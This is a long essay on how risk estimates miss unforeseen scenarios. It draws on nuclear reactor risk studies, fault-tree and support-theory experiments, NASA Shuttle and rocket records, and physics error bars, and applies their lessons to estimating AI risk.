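Drouin and colleagues' distinction between known and unknown gaps in a nuclear risk model isn't entirely consistent. Their examples of known gaps include phenomena that nobody has recognised, which seem to belong with the unknown ones.

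A plant operator who wants permission for a change can deal with a known gap in the model in three ways. The operator can add the missing scenario, show that it is too minor to affect the decision (which risk analysts call screening), or narrow the request. For example, if the model doesn't cover accidents while the reactor is shut down, the operator can restrict the change to equipment that plays no part in a shutdown.

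Some hazards can be screened out without arithmetic. An avalanche, for example, can't hit a plant in the middle of a desert. For other hazards, the analyst makes a deliberately pessimistic calculation. The most pessimistic kind, a bounding analysis, combines the worst credible outcome with an upper limit on how often it could happen. For fires in one room, the analyst might assume the highest plausible number of fires, suppose that each one destroys all the equipment in the room, and ignore the sprinklers. If the risk is still negligible, the room can stay out of the model. If an operator leaves a gap without adequate justification, its application will probably be rejected.

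An AI developer whose threat model covers only outside users has the same options. It could add its own employees to the threat model, state that its estimate excludes them, or calculate a pessimistic upper bound on the harm they could do. Stating the exclusion takes the least work, but the estimate then can't support a claim about the total risk.

Bounding fails for unknown scenarios because the analyst chooses the worst outcome from the known ones. Drouin and colleagues count an outcome as credible only if relevant experts could believe it and it has a sound technical basis. They recommend safety margins, monitoring the plant after a change, and correcting whatever goes wrong.

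The regulator's review process also provides some margin. Its staff ask for more justification as the calculated risk approaches the acceptable limit, and they ask for the least when the average estimate is about a tenth of the limit or less. At exactly a tenth, the missing scenarios could add up to nine times the calculated risk before the total exceeded the limit, but nothing guarantees that the missing risk is that small.

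### The car that won't start

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure, in this case a car that won't start, and branches into its possible causes. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, mischief and "all other problems". Students estimated how many of 100 delayed trips were due to each branch. The instructions included a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover everything.

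Other students saw a tree with three of the six named branches missing. Removing a branch doesn't make cars more reliable, so the trips that belonged to the missing branches should have gone to "all other problems", but most of them didn't. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The last column of the table is calculated from the figures Slovic and colleagues report.

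| Who answered, and which branches were missing | "All other" in the full tree | What it should have become | What it became | Share of the missing probability that moved there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

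People assigned the rest of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. For example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% among students who saw the first shortened tree.

The mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability to the right place and the students only 16%, so Slovic and colleagues seem slightly harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. But the two groups of mechanics had just 13 and 16 members, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The mechanics' figure for "all other problems" was still less than half of what it should have been.

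These results show whether people's estimates were consistent, not whether they were accurate. The "should have become" column is based on the answers of people who saw the full tree, and they could have been wrong about cars. Their 7.8% for "all other problems" may also have been too low, because they never saw a tree with more branches.

A second experiment found the same pattern, and people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore distort how people divide the risk among its causes and, more worryingly, lower their estimate of the total.

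Slovic and colleagues explain this by availability, the habit of judging an event likely if examples come easily to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested that explanation against two others: ambiguity, where people are unsure which causes belong under which branch, and credibility, where they trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. A reader who trusts a careful team's list of AI threats may rightly infer that the omitted ones are less important, but only to the extent that the team could have known about them.

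### Descriptions and their support

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, developed a general account of such effects. They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A has a level of support, s(A), which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone weighs A against an alternative B, the probability they give A is

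P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting a description into its parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, tends to increase its support. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose A has a support of 3 and B has a support of 7, so A gets a probability of 30%. If someone then describes B as two specific possibilities with a combined support of 11, the probability of A falls to 3 ÷ 14, or 21%, though nobody has learned anything about A or B.

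Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect among doctors. They described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" received 50% on average with the short list, but the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together received 69% with the long list, although they covered the same cases. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

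In the formula's terms, the doctors with the short list gave all other possibilities combined as much support as the two named diagnoses, so the ratio of support for the others to support for those two was 1. Naming three more possibilities raised that ratio to 69 ÷ 31, or about 2.2.

The doctors may have forgotten appendicitis until they saw it on the list. Forgetting can't explain another of the experiments, in which 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, which ranged from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The outcomes covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added to 100%, but the averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add to 164%. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so they had little reason to take the question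 as a hint about the answer.

When there were only two possibilities, the excess disappeared. One group of medical students put the same patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and another group put his chance of dying during it at 21%, for a total of 99%. So people seem to give too much weight to a named outcome when it has several alternatives that nobody has named.

Naming more possibilities also affected decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues told medical students about a patient with a fever and a headache. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did.

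### When a longer list helps

A short list can lead people to underestimate risk, but a longer one doesn't always make their estimates more accurate. In the heart attack experiment, every group's average estimate was higher than the frequency in published medical data. Naming each outcome separately had made the estimates too high.

Unpacking can also lower estimates. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing typical examples of a category made no difference to the probability people gave it, while listing untypical ones lowered it. People may think death from "asthma, the flu or some other natural cause" is less likely than death from "a natural cause", because asthma and flu bring to mind a small part of the category. A report that illustrates AI risk with its strangest scenarios could lower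 readers' estimates in the same way.

Support theory explains how people can assign a vague description less probability than they assign its parts in total. The AI Impacts survey produced a more extreme result, in which the median probability for just one part, catastrophe through losing control of AI, was higher than the median for AI catastrophe overall.

Suppose an AI developer asks experts how likely its model is to help someone attack a water system, and they say 2%. It then asks about four routes to such an attack separately, and they say 1% for each, which adds up to about 4%. The experts' answers contradict each other, but they don't show which total is closer to the truth. A developer that publishes twelve detailed scenarios may therefore seem to have a more dangerous product than a competitor that publishes three. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities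 described in similar detail, and following the same advice would make AI risk estimates easier to compare.

AI safety tests mostly cover familiar risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests. Of these, 170 use fixed prompts or templates to check for risks that researchers already understand. Another 33 test for new examples of familiar kinds of failure, and five cover problems that other machine learning researchers have documented but safety testers usually ignore. Only two test for behaviour that nobody anticipated. Only 72 of the 210 include a statement of which risks they leave out.

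Those two exceptions are encouraging because Yu and colleagues credit them with finding behaviour that nobody had predicted, such as groups of AI systems copying one another. Open-ended searches can therefore uncover some unknown scenarios, but they can't show how many remain.

### A hypothesis that predicts nothing

The experiments show that people handle "all other problems" inconsistently, but not how a perfectly consistent person should handle them when nobody can supply the full tree. Philosophers call "everything not listed" the catch-all, and it causes trouble for the usual method of learning from evidence.

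Suppose that a reviewer considers three hypotheses about a new AI model. It is safe (70%), it is dangerous in a way that the reviewer understands (20%), or "something else" is true (10%). The model then passes a set of safety tests. A safe model would have a 90% chance of passing, and a model with the familiar danger would have a 30% chance. According to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, the chance that the model is safe is now

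(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × c)

where c is the chance of passing if "something else" is true. But "something else" makes no predictions, so the reviewer has no way to work out c. If c is 0, the model is 91% likely to be safe. If c is 1, it is 80% likely. The probability of the catch-all itself either falls from 10% to zero or rises to 13%, so the reviewer can't even tell whether passing the tests is evidence for or against an unknown danger.

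This problem is less severe when the catch-all covers events instead of theories. A catch-all such as "a catastrophe by some route not on the list" does imply that such catastrophes will sometimes occur, so each year without one is slight evidence that they are rare. That supports Kaplan and Garrick's view that analysts can use ordinary evidence to estimate the probability of "other" scenarios. But this evidence is useful only if the future resembles the past, which is doubtful for a technology that changes every few months.

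### Reserving, comparing and revising

The philosopher Abner Shimony (1970), in *Scientific Inference*, proposed giving the catch-all some probability anyway, and transferring part of it to each new hypothesis that someone thinks of. John Earman (1992), in *Bayes or Bust?*, pointed out that doing this repeatedly gives later hypotheses low probabilities merely because people thought of them late. If the catch-all starts at 10% and each new hypothesis gets half of what is left, the first gets 5%, the second 2.5% and the fifth about 0.3%.

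In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), Wesley Salmon recommended avoiding the catch-all by comparing only the hypotheses that people have stated. In the example of the safety tests, the odds that the model is safe rather than dangerous in the familiar way rise from 3.5 to 1 to 10.5 to 1, whatever the value of c. This approach works well for scientists who want to know which of two theories is better, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to release an AI model. Odds of 10.5 to 1 mean that the model is 91% likely to be safe if the catch-all has a probability of zero, but only 9% likely if the catch-all has a probability of 90%.

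In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that people who become aware of a new possibility should lower the probabilities of all the old ones by the same proportion, which leaves the ratios between them unchanged. For example, a driver might blame the battery with 60% probability and the fuel system with 40%, then learn that the ignition could also be at fault. If the driver gives the ignition 20%, the battery falls to 48% and the fuel system to 32%, so the battery is still 1.5 times as likely as the fuel system.

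The rule doesn't determine how much probability the ignition should get. In the fault-tree experiment, the students thought the battery was 1.4 times as likely as the fuel system with both the full tree and the first shortened tree. That is almost exactly what the rule requires, yet they gave "all other problems" less than a third of what it should have received. The mechanics didn't follow the rule, since their ratio fell from 4.3 to 2.1. In later work, Karni and Vierø extended their theory to people who expect to discover possibilities they can't yet describe.

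Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that even the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, a man's partner says she is working late, but he sees her go into his best friend's house. He concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party for him, which hadn't occurred to him. He should now think an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, because the party explains what he saw without an affair.

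The same could happen with AI. A developer may think that amateurs are a greater threat than professional criminals because it has recorded many clumsy attacks. If someone then points out that professionals could stage clumsy attacks as a distraction, the developer should reconsider how the two threats compare, as well as add the new scenario to its list.

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson also argue that people can learn to recognise when they are likely to be missing something. A mechanic who has repaired the same type of car for 15 years has more reason to trust a list of possible faults than an engineer with a prototype does. This kind of judgement is probably the best guide to the size of a reserve. It supports a larger reserve for a new kind of AI system than for a small update to an old one, but it gives no exact figure for either.

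### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks the history of science gives good reason to expect missing possibilities. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he considers theories that scientists accepted because they had ruled out every alternative they could think of. That method works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argues that scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fitted the evidence of the day just as well.

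Stanford's main example is heredity. Charles Darwin assumed that children resemble their parents because the parents' bodies send material to the next generation. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered the idea that parent and child resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. If Darwin could miss such an important alternative, today's scientists are probably missing some too.

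Michael Devitt (2011) replied in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?* that scientific methods have improved, which would make past failures a poor guide to how much present scientists are missing. This resembles komponisto's argument about Lord Kelvin. Scott Alexander's answer to that argument, that improvement should be checked against the record, also applies here. Stanford (2019) adds, in *Unconceived Alternatives and Conservatism in Science*, that modern peer review and funding may discourage scientists from exploring unusual theories.

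Devitt's reply is stronger for mature sciences than for AI risk. Chemists have had two centuries to look for alternatives to the atomic theory and have tested it in many ways. Threat models for advanced AI are only a few years old, and the technology keeps changing. But Stanford's examples are deep theories about things nobody could observe at the time. A missing threat scenario may be much more ordinary, such as two cables that run too close together, which would give a determined group of critics a better chance of finding it.

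### A number for unforeseen risks

Few published risk estimates include a probability for a catch-all category. *The Precipice* (2020) has one, as part of Toby Ord's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He defines this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction. He gives "unforeseen" risks from human activity a probability of about 1 in 30, about a fifth of his total of 1 in 6. He gives engineered pandemics the same probability and AI that doesn't share human goals 1 in 10.

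Ord presents these figures as judgements rather than calculations, and says each could easily be three times too high or too low. The figure for unforeseen risks could therefore be from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10.

Ord supports a substantial figure for unforeseen risks mainly with a historical argument. If the leading scientists of 1930 had been asked to list the existential risks of the next hundred years, he argues, they would have missed most of the ones in his book. Engineered pandemics and AI account for about four-fifths of his total, and neither would likely have been on that list. If today's experts were missing as large a share, the unforeseen risks would be about four times as large as all the others combined. Ord's much lower figure makes sense only if experts have become better at foreseeing risks, or if most of the technologies they can't foresee will arrive too late to matter this century.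 Both are plausible, but one comparison with 1930 can't establish how much they should lower the estimate.

Humanity's survival so far tells us very little about the risk from unlisted scenarios. People have had the power to cause a global catastrophe for about 80 years. If the risk from unlisted sources had been a constant 1 in 30 per century, the chance of surviving those 80 years would have been 97%. If the risk had been ten times as high, or 1 in 3, the chance would still have been 72%. Survival is therefore only 1.3 times as likely under the lower figure, and even this ratio overstates the evidence, because nobody would be around to observe a record that ended in extinction.

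A better estimate of the risk from missing scenarios would draw on how often researchers have added serious new risks to their lists, or how often surprises have caused failures in other fields, where statisticians have ways to estimate unseen cases. This evidence would still have to come from smaller failures than the one Ord is estimating.

His figure is also hard to combine with estimates of AI risk because it covers all human activity, and he doesn't say how much of it concerns AI. An AI danger that nobody has yet described might belong with the unforeseen risks or already be part of the 1 in 10. Adding 1 in 30 to Carlsmith's 5% would therefore count some dangers twice and include others unrelated to AI.

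## How large the missing risk has been in other fields

One way to estimate the risk a model leaves out is to compare old risk estimates with what happened later. For new reactors and rockets, the real risk has usually been between one and ten times the figure a detailed model gave or would have given. Where the original estimate was extremely low, the real risk could be more than 1,000 times the estimate. The evidence comes from a small number of accidents, and people mostly study the projects that failed.

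### Core melts, predicted and observed

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known as WASH-1400. According to the NRC, it was the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. The study put the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Three years later, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the study for the NRC in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They could not tell whether this probability was too high or too low, and were sure only that the study had "greatly understated" its error bounds. Cautious regulatory assumptions pushed the estimate up, and so did ignoring operators' ability to improvise during an accident, as they had at Browns Ferry. Weak treatment of failures with a common cause pushed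 it down. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed.

Lewis and colleagues thought it was impossible in principle to list every possible accident. They asked analysts to show, with reasonable assurance, that the risk they had left out was small. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

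The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electric power industry's research body, had also reviewed the study and was less worried. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, they were off by a factor of less than four.

In March 1979, six months after the committee reported, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. WASH-1400 had named small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and both played a part in the accident. But it had not allowed for confusing control-room instruments, which made such an accident likely by leaving the operators unable to work out what was wrong.

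In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett compared the prediction with worldwide experience through 2012. By then there had been three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in 15,080 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The first, third and fifth rows of the table follow their comparison, and the other rows count the same accidents differently.

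| Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Ratio to WASH-1400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, worldwide | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| All three, with Fukushima's three melted reactors counted separately | 15,080 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.6 |
| Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, early years only | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Fukushima, later years only | 11,080 | 1 in 11,000 | 1.8 |
| Fukushima, as the only accident from a cause that analysts had modelled | 15,080 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |
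| Three Mile Island, American reactors only | about 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 |

The ratio of ten is probably too high, because a period that ends soon after an accident will show an unusually high accident rate. Even the ratio of four is uncertain. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents. Three accidents are compatible with any true ratio from about 0.8 to 12.

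Defenders of nuclear power can also object that the comparison mixes different kinds of reactor. WASH-1400 was about American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design unlike any of them. Reactors and risk models have also changed since WASH-1400. Plant owners redesigned control rooms after Three Mile Island, and according to an NRC document, a later study of five plants updated, extended and improved on WASH-1400. The lower rate since Chernobyl fits this objection, though it rests on a single accident. The objection is a good reason not to apply a factor of four to a modern plant, but it doesn't justify the 1975 estimate, because plant owners fixed the control rooms only after an accident had exposed an existing risk.

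In the fifth row, the study seems to have been about right for the accidents it covered, but analysts decided which accidents counted as "known" after the accidents had happened. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would put Fukushima among the underestimated risks, which would leave no accidents in that row.

### Two estimates for the Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

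Before the accident, NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket and that very careful selection and inspection might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

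The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two of the vehicles with their crews, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is a rate of 1 in 67.5, which is 1.5 times the engineers' estimate and about 1,500 times the managers'. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million, so we can reject it. But two losses are too few to choose between more reasonable estimates, because any average risk between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 19 would fit the record.

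Formal estimates of the Shuttle's risk rose and fell rather than moving steadily towards the truth. Benjamin and colleagues list an estimate from the early 1980s, based on engineering judgement, of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year or so later, another consultant made more use of failure data and got about 1 in 35. NASA's first in-house risk model, in 1995, covered only part of the vehicle and gave 1 in 131. An unpublished revision in 1998 gave 1 in 234. After the loss of Columbia, full models gave between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90.

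NASA analysts then used the final model to estimate the risk on earlier flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk fell almost tenfold over the programme, but in steps, and that it barely improved during the first 25 flights. Benjamin and colleagues give the risk on the first flight as 1 in 12. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, cites a newspaper report that gives a slightly higher figure. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. It later rose by about 80%, when NASA complied with an order to stop using Freon to apply the fuel tank's insulating foam and more debris began to hit the vehicle. Changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

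These figures benefit from hindsight, which may also have made them too high. At 1 in 12 per flight, NASA should have expected to lose about two vehicles in the first 25 flights, but it lost one. The difference could easily be luck, or it could mean that people who build a risk model after two disasters overestimate how likely those disasters were.

### NASA's margin for unknown and underappreciated risks

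Engineers routinely add a reserve to a project's budget or a spacecraft's planned weight. In NASA-funded work, Benjamin and colleagues wanted a similar reserve for safety, to cover what they called "unknown and underappreciated" risk. This includes scenarios that nobody listed and listed scenarios whose importance nobody understood.

The missing risk for the Shuttle was estimated as the difference between two versions of the retrospective model. The first is the original, and the second leaves out what the two accidents taught NASA. The second version replaces the early probabilities of a debris strike and of a solid rocket failure with the much lower values that applied after NASA had dealt with both problems. Just before Challenger's last flight, the total risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time.

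For other rockets, there was usually no risk model to compare with, so the estimates come from failure records. Across 19 launch systems first flown between 1957 and 1998, about 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. For three families of rocket, there are also estimates of how much of the early failure rate came from causes unknown at the time. The total risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers built in a great hurry, and about three times for the American Atlas. For Delta, the total and known risks were about equal, because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

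These comparisons led to suggested margins, shown here in simplified form. A ratio of 4 means the missing risk is four times the known risk, so the total is five times the known risk.

| Kind of system | Missing risk ÷ known risk | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | 0 | Four rocket families after 125 flights |
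| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety as the priority | About 1 | Delta |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety still comes first | About 2 | The Shuttle, recalculated with its post-Columbia improvements |
| The same, but cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety, and management tends to be hierarchical | About 4 | The Shuttle, with some support from reactors |
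| Extreme time pressure and technology well beyond what the organisation knows | Up to 9 | Molniya and Soyuz |

Suppose NASA tolerates at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew on a vehicle in the fourth row. The known risks must then total no more than 1 in 500, which leaves four-fifths of the allowance for risks the analysts have missed. NASA still uses this approach. In the *NASA Risk Management Handbook*, Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues (2024) tell teams on the agency's most important projects to estimate the missing risk by comparing the historical total risk with the sum of the risks from known scenarios.

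The margins are less precise than they look in a table. The evidence for a ratio of about 1 is Delta's record, which itself implies a ratio of about 0. The early failure rates depend on the method of calculation, and other analysts have calculated significantly different rates from the same launch records. Nobody knows what probability a careful analyst would have given to a debris strike in 1981.

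The margin also combines two kinds of error, scenarios that were missing from the analysis and scenarios that were listed but underestimated. Both Shuttle accidents came from hazards that engineers already knew about. The rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold, and foam from the tank could damage the vehicle. Both scenarios were listed, but with probabilities that were too low. The Shuttle's factor of five is therefore mostly evidence about underestimated scenarios and provides little evidence about missing ones.

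Multiplying the known risk by a fixed number makes sense only if the known and missing risks rise and fall together. Benjamin and colleagues argue that they often do, because a good fix tends to protect against more than the accident that prompted it. After Columbia, for example, crews photographed the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs would also have shown damage from tiny meteoroids. A narrow fix, such as an AI developer blocking only the particular jailbreaks it has seen, leaves the missing risk unchanged. If the known risk is 1% and the missing risk is 4%, the total is five times the known risk. A fix that cuts only the known risk to 0.01% leaves a total of 4.01%, but multiplying the new known risk by five would give 0.05%, which is about 80 times too low.

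### Error bars in physics and climate science

Physics offers a better test of overconfidence than accidents do, because physicists have measured the same quantities many times and now know the correct values very precisely. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared historical measurements with later, better ones and found that the true values fell outside the reported error bars more often than they should have.

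In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4. In 1941 he revised it to 299,776, with the same uncertainty. The modern value is 299,792.458, which is within the 1929 error bar but differs from the 1941 figure by more than four times the stated uncertainty. Physicists usually calculate an error bar from the sources of error they know about, so it leaves out any fault in the apparatus that nobody has noticed. They may also look hard for mistakes when a result is surprising and stop looking once it agrees with earlier work.

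Alexander Shlyakhter, a physicist who turned to risk analysis, proposed a way to widen error bars to allow for such faults. The usual calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve whose width is the reported standard deviation. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, treated the true width as unknown but at least as large as the reported one:

true width = reported width × (1 + u × |z|)

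Here z is a random draw from a standard bell curve, |z| is its size ignoring the sign, and u measures how large unsuspected errors tend to be compared with suspected ones. An analyst chooses u based on how wrong past estimates in the field turned out to be. A value of about 1 suits many physics measurements, but Shlyakhter found that forecasts of energy use needed a higher one.

With u equal to 1, the true value has about a 26% chance of lying outside a stated 95% range, instead of 5%, and the range would have to be nearly twice as wide to be a true 95% range. The effect on extreme errors is far greater. The chance that the true value is more than four standard deviations from the estimate is 0.006% on the ordinary bell curve and about 4% with Shlyakhter's correction, or 700 times as high. A modest amount of overconfidence hardly matters for everyday errors, but it can make a calculated one-in-ten-thousand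 risk almost meaningless.

Climate scientists have made a similar correction by judgement. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published temperature projections based on dozens of computer models. For the scenario with the highest emissions, the middle 90% of model results ran from 2.6°C to 4.8°C of warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a 90% chance, but it called warming within this range only "likely", which means a chance of at least 66%. This raised the chance of an outcome outside the range from 10% to as much as 34%.

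The IPCC did this because the models could agree and still be wrong. Many of them share assumptions and code, and nobody had chosen them to cover everything scientists are unsure about. The downgrade was an expert judgement, not a measured error rate, and nobody can check it against the outcome until the end of the century. In its next report, in 2021, the IPCC did give "very likely" ranges for future warming. By then it could narrow the projections using observed warming and a better estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, instead of relying on the spread of the models alone.

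### When nothing has gone wrong yet

An analyst with no failures to count can still set an upper limit on the failure rate. If each trial has a probability p of failing, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, an analyst who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ n. This means a higher rate would produce no failures in that many trials less than 5% of the time.

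The Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last flight. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 24, or 1 in 8, for the risk per flight. The retrospective estimate of 1 in 12 is within that limit, so the 24 successes were not good evidence that the Shuttle was safe. NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 this way.

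The rule assumes that the trials are independent and equally likely to fail. It also ignores everything about a trial except whether it succeeded. Before the accident, hot gas had partly burned through O-rings on several flights. NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three because a ring had burned only a third as deep as it would have to before failing. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to burn at all, so any damage was a warning that something was wrong. He compared the officials' argument to a Russian roulette player taking comfort from surviving the first shot.

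An AI developer might test a model's safeguards with 3,000 attempts to get around them, all of which fail. By the rule of three, fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts like these should succeed. But real attackers learn from failure, and once one of them posts a working method online, everyone else can copy it. The success rate may then rise from almost zero to almost 100% within a day, even though the safeguards haven't changed.

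Frequent updates can also reduce the number of tests that count. Suppose a developer releases a new version every month and tests each one 300 times without a failure. If each version can behave differently, only the 300 tests of the current one count, and the limit is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. The year's 3,600 clean tests would support a limit of 3 ÷ 3,600, or about 0.08%, only if all the versions behaved the same way.

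### Kinds of failure not yet seen

A different tool estimates how much of the future will consist of things that have never happened before. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed it from their codebreaking work in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is approximately

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations

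Suppose a company has recorded 200 incidents of 40 kinds, 12 of which have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate is 12 ÷ 200, so there is about a 6% chance that the next incident will be of a kind the company has never seen. To see why, imagine removing one of the 200 incidents at random and treating it as the next to arrive. It would look new only if it were the sole example of its kind, which is true of 12 of the 200.

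The estimate is valid only if incidents are independent and the probability of each kind stays constant. It measures how often new kinds of incident will occur but not how bad they will be, so the 6% could consist entirely of trivial faults or include a catastrophe.

The answer depends on how finely the analyst sorts the incidents. The three core-melt accidents each happened in a different way, so the estimated chance that the next one will also be new is 3 ÷ 3, or 100%. If Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both count as operator error, only Fukushima has a category to itself, and the estimate falls to 1 in 3. The method needs a long record with sensible categories, which doesn't exist for disasters.

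Feynman made a rougher estimate of the same kind for the Shuttle's main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. Engineers had apparently fixed many of the problems, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this implied a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. NASA's managers had claimed 1 in 100,000. No Shuttle was ever lost because of a main engine, but even with a risk of 1 in 500 per flight, there would have been a 76% chance of no such losses in 135 flights.

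Both estimates would probably be too low for AI misuse. When a developer blocks the common kinds of attack, attackers have a reason to try uncommon ones, so the share of new kinds should rise above its past level. New abilities add to the underestimate by making new kinds of failure possible. A chatbot that can only write text can't make an unauthorised payment, so its incident record can't include one, but such payments become possible once the developer connects it to a bank account.

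### What an AI analyst can take from the ratios

The best-known cases in this literature are well known because something went wrong, and this alone can make good estimates look bad. If 20 rocket programmes each fly 50 times, and each flight has a 1 in 1,000 risk of failure that analysts have estimated perfectly, there is a 63% chance that at least one rocket will be lost. A historian who studied only a programme that lost one rocket would find a failure rate of 1 in 50 and conclude that its analysts had underestimated the risk twentyfold.

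Some risk estimates have been too high, though these errors attract less attention. During the Apollo programme, a NASA calculation put the chance of success below 5%. Six of the seven attempts to land on the Moon succeeded, and no astronaut died in space. NASA's administrator had feared that such numbers would do irreparable harm, and the agency gave up numerical risk assessment. That decision may be one reason managers later believed that the chance of losing a Space Shuttle on a given flight was 1 in 100,000.

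The launch records and the physical constants are less open to this objection because nobody selected them for their failures. They support the view that new systems are riskier than mature ones and that experts' ranges are too narrow. But the launch records mostly compare early flights with later ones rather than predictions with outcomes, so they are only indirect evidence of how wrong risk models tend to be.

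With that reservation, the ratios are useful for estimates close to a limit. If a developer calculates a 0.5% chance of serious harm and its limit is 1%, its margin for missing risk is only a factor of two. In the engineering cases, the missing risk has often exceeded that margin. AI development also resembles the lower rows of the NASA table, since it involves new technology, strong commercial pressure and systems whose behaviour their designers can't fully predict. As a starting figure, an analyst would have more reason to assume that the total risk is five times the known risk than to assume it is twice the known risk.

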